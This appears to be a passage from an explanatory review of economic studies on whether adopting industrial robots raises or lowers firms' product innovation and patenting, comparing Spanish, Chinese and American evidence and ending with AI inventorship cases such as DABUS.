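But the same timing suggests that the new products may have led firms to buy the robots. Suppose a maker of washing machines launches a new range every 12 years and buys robots to build it. It would launch few products in the years after the robots arrived, even if the robots had no effect on its inventiveness. Subtracting the change in other firms would not remove this pattern, because the launch determines when the firm buys its robots. However, a product cycle does not easily explain why the fall kept getting deeper, so it may account for only part of the result.

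Robots may also take up engineers' attention, since a firm that has just installed them can gain a lot by learning to run them better. And some workers who leave after automation may have helped design products as well as make them, a possibility the survey could not test.

The type of robot matters too. Spain's robot boom in the 1990s came largely from the car industry, and most of the robots in the survey were suited to making large numbers of a few similar products. Antonioli and colleagues write that such machines are certainly not methods of invention, unlike robots that search for materials or test designs. Cockburn and colleagues took the same view of industrial robots.

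An earlier version of the study, *Robot Adoption and Innovation Activities* (Antonioli, Marzucchi and colleagues, 2022), had a more favourable result. It found no fall in new products among firms that invested heavily in machinery. The quarter that invested most also increased their research spending, although they did not introduce more products. The 2024 article leaves this analysis out. It also adjusts for research spending. If robots lead a firm to do more research and that research leads to new products, the adjustment hides part of the benefit.

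### Positive results from Spain, Finland and China

Alguacil and colleagues (2022) used the same Spanish survey and found that firms were slightly more likely to introduce a new product when they adopted robots. The result was only weakly significant and came from a side test in a study of exports. According to Antonioli and colleagues, the test did not follow firms over time or properly control for research spending. It also counted firms as adopters only if they had robots in one period and none in the period before.

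These are reasonable objections, though they come from a team with a conflicting result. The two studies' results may also differ less than they seem to. Alguacil and colleagues looked at the time of adoption, when the fall in the 2024 study was smallest. At that point, the chance of a new product in the 2024 study had hardly changed from two periods earlier.

A Finnish study by Hirvonen and colleagues, which Antonioli and colleagues also describe, found that firms offered a wider range of products after adopting advanced manufacturing technology. Most of the firms were small or medium-sized, and small firms in Spain had no clear fall either. But the technology included laser cutters and design software as well as welding robots, and design software directly helps firms develop new products.

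Some of the strongest claims that robots increase invention come from China. The American think tank ITIF summarises a 2023 study by Lei Wang, Yahong Zhou and Benjamin Chiao of Chinese manufacturers from 2003 to 2013, which found that a 1 per cent rise in the number of robots per 10,000 workers was associated with a rise of 0.03 percentage points in patent applications. If that means 0.03 per cent more applications, doubling the number of robots per worker would be associated with only about 2 per cent more applications.

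Most of the increase seems to be in utility models, a cheaper kind of patent for smaller improvements. They rose by 0.025 points and design patents by 0.003, which would leave only 0.002 for full invention patents if the categories add up. The robot figures came from the IFR, which counts robots by country and industry rather than by company. The study therefore probably shows that firms patented more in industries with more robots, but not that the firms patenting more were the ones with the robots.

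An earlier study of Chinese industries by Liu and colleagues (2020) also linked greater robot use to more patents, especially in low-tech industries. Both studies cover years when robot use and patenting were growing quickly in China. Fast-growing industries may simply have had more money for both.

### American firms: more research, fewer patents

Cong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automation-Induced Innovation Shift*, studied American listed companies from 2004 to 2019. They had no count of each company's robots, so they counted words in annual reports:

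robot exposure = mentions of robot-related terms ÷ total words in the report

The terms include "industrial robot" and "install robot", but also "robot price", "rise of robot" and "artificial intelligence". Across industries, this measure has a correlation of only 0.14 with the number of robots per worker, so it accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. It may reflect what companies discuss more than what machines they own.

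For some estimates, Cong and colleagues replaced the word counts with an instrumental variable, the number of robots per worker in the same industries in five European countries. The table shows what happened when exposure rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much firms differ.

| Outcome | Change | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending as a share of assets | Up 0.19, from an average of 0.46 | European robots as instrument |
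| Research spending as a share of sales | Up 0.63, from an average of 0.48 | European robots as instrument |
| Patents in the same year | Down 12% | Word counts only |
| Patents one year later | Down 16% | Word counts only |
| Patents two years later | Down 16% | Word counts only |

A 16 per cent fall in patents is large, though the text calls it slight. The changes in research spending are very large, and 46 per cent of assets is a surprising amount for the average company in such a broad sample to spend on research each year. Because the two sets of results use different methods, they cannot be combined to work out how much less each dollar of research produced. The fall in patents could also have another cause, since a struggling company might both write more about automation and patent less because it wants to cut costs.

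The companies' patents also moved towards AI. Cong and colleagues measured how closely the citations in each patent resembled those in AI patents, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.27, and it rose by about 0.08 with one standard deviation more exposure. The increase was about twice as large in companies with more AI patents before 2004. Some of it may reflect a shift towards robotics, since the AI keywords, taken from Cockburn and colleagues, include robotics terms.

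The suggested reason is that robots produce data, which AI needs. When Amazon bought the warehouse-robot maker Kiva in 2012, it gained records of how the robots moved, what went wrong and how much power they used. This is the closest that company records come to showing a feedback loop in which robots improve AI and AI improves robots. But the study measured only which fields companies patented in, not whether their robots improved.

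Cong and colleagues argue that patents fell because AI inventions cost more, but the difference in cost looks too small to explain the fall. An AI patent takes about 4 per cent more inventors than other patents and 5 per cent more of their time, so a company that switched entirely to AI would lose only about 5 per cent of its patents, and these companies were also spending more on research. Cong and colleagues also suggest that companies may have moved towards basic research, which leads to fewer patents. This explanation is more promising, because later patents drew on and influenced a wider range of fields.

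It is unclear whether patents eventually recover. In the 2024 version, the effect on the total number of patents over several years shrank towards zero as the period got longer. The single-year estimates stayed negative for ten years, although most of the later ones were too imprecise to mean much. The newer version, Cong, Lu and colleagues (2025), describes a "J-curve", in which patents drop at first and companies benefit later.

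### Why the studies disagree

| Study | How it measures robots | How it measures invention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonioli and colleagues, Spain | Firms' survey answers | New products | Fewer, most clearly after several years |
| Alguacil and colleagues, Spain | Firms' survey answers | New products | Slightly more at first |
| Wang and colleagues, China | Robots per 10,000 workers | Patent applications | More |
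| Cong and colleagues, United States | Words in annual reports | Patents | Fewer at first |

Some of these results could be compatible, because a firm can patent an invention without selling a new product. A factory that designs a better fixture for its robots, for example, may patent the fixture and still sell the same goods. It would count as more inventive in the Chinese study but not in the Spanish one. This cannot explain all the results, though, since patents fell in the American study.

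National conditions probably matter too. Chinese manufacturers were expanding so fast that many could afford both robots and research, while many Spanish firms were in mature industries where spending on one left less money for the other. The studies also cover different machines, from the welding arms of the 1990s to anything an American company might call automation.

The Spanish study by Antonioli and colleagues deserves the most weight, because it records which firms had robots, follows them for years and counts the new products they introduced. It suggests that factory robots do not make firms more inventive, and that large firms may introduce fewer new products after adopting them. The size of that fall is uncertain, and findings from one country, where the car industry led a boom in robot use, may not apply elsewhere.

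If firms that buy robots invent less, invention overall would not necessarily fall. Their orders help pay for research at robot makers, and comparing buyers with other manufacturers leaves out that research. Smaller rivals might also introduce the products that the large firms no longer pursue.

None of these studies separates laboratory robots from factory robots, although some companies have both. Keisner and colleagues note that Pfizer and Abbott hold patents on robotics and automation, and that some companies and laboratories have their own automation groups. Surveying companies about when their research departments first used robots, and what they launched afterwards, would be a much more direct test.

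### What patents leave out

Patents are easy to count but vary enormously in value. Economists can give more weight to patents that later ones cite, as Cong and colleagues did in some of their estimates, or count only inventions for which a firm sought protection in at least two countries, as Hémous and colleagues did. Neither method counts inventions that companies keep secret, which is a particular problem for robots because much of the progress is in software.

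Patent records also cannot show how much of an invention is a machine's work, because the major patent systems accept only people as inventors. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule by naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light. He lost before the European Patent Office's board of appeal in 2021, an American appeals court in 2022, and the UK Supreme Court in 2023.

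People can patent inventions they make with a machine's help if they contribute enough to count as inventors. A chemist who designs a catalyst by hand and one who develops it with a self-driving laboratory would therefore look the same in patent records. If the laboratory did so much that nobody qualified as the inventor, the company couldn't patent the catalyst and might have to keep it secret. Patent counts could then fall even while robots were inventing more.
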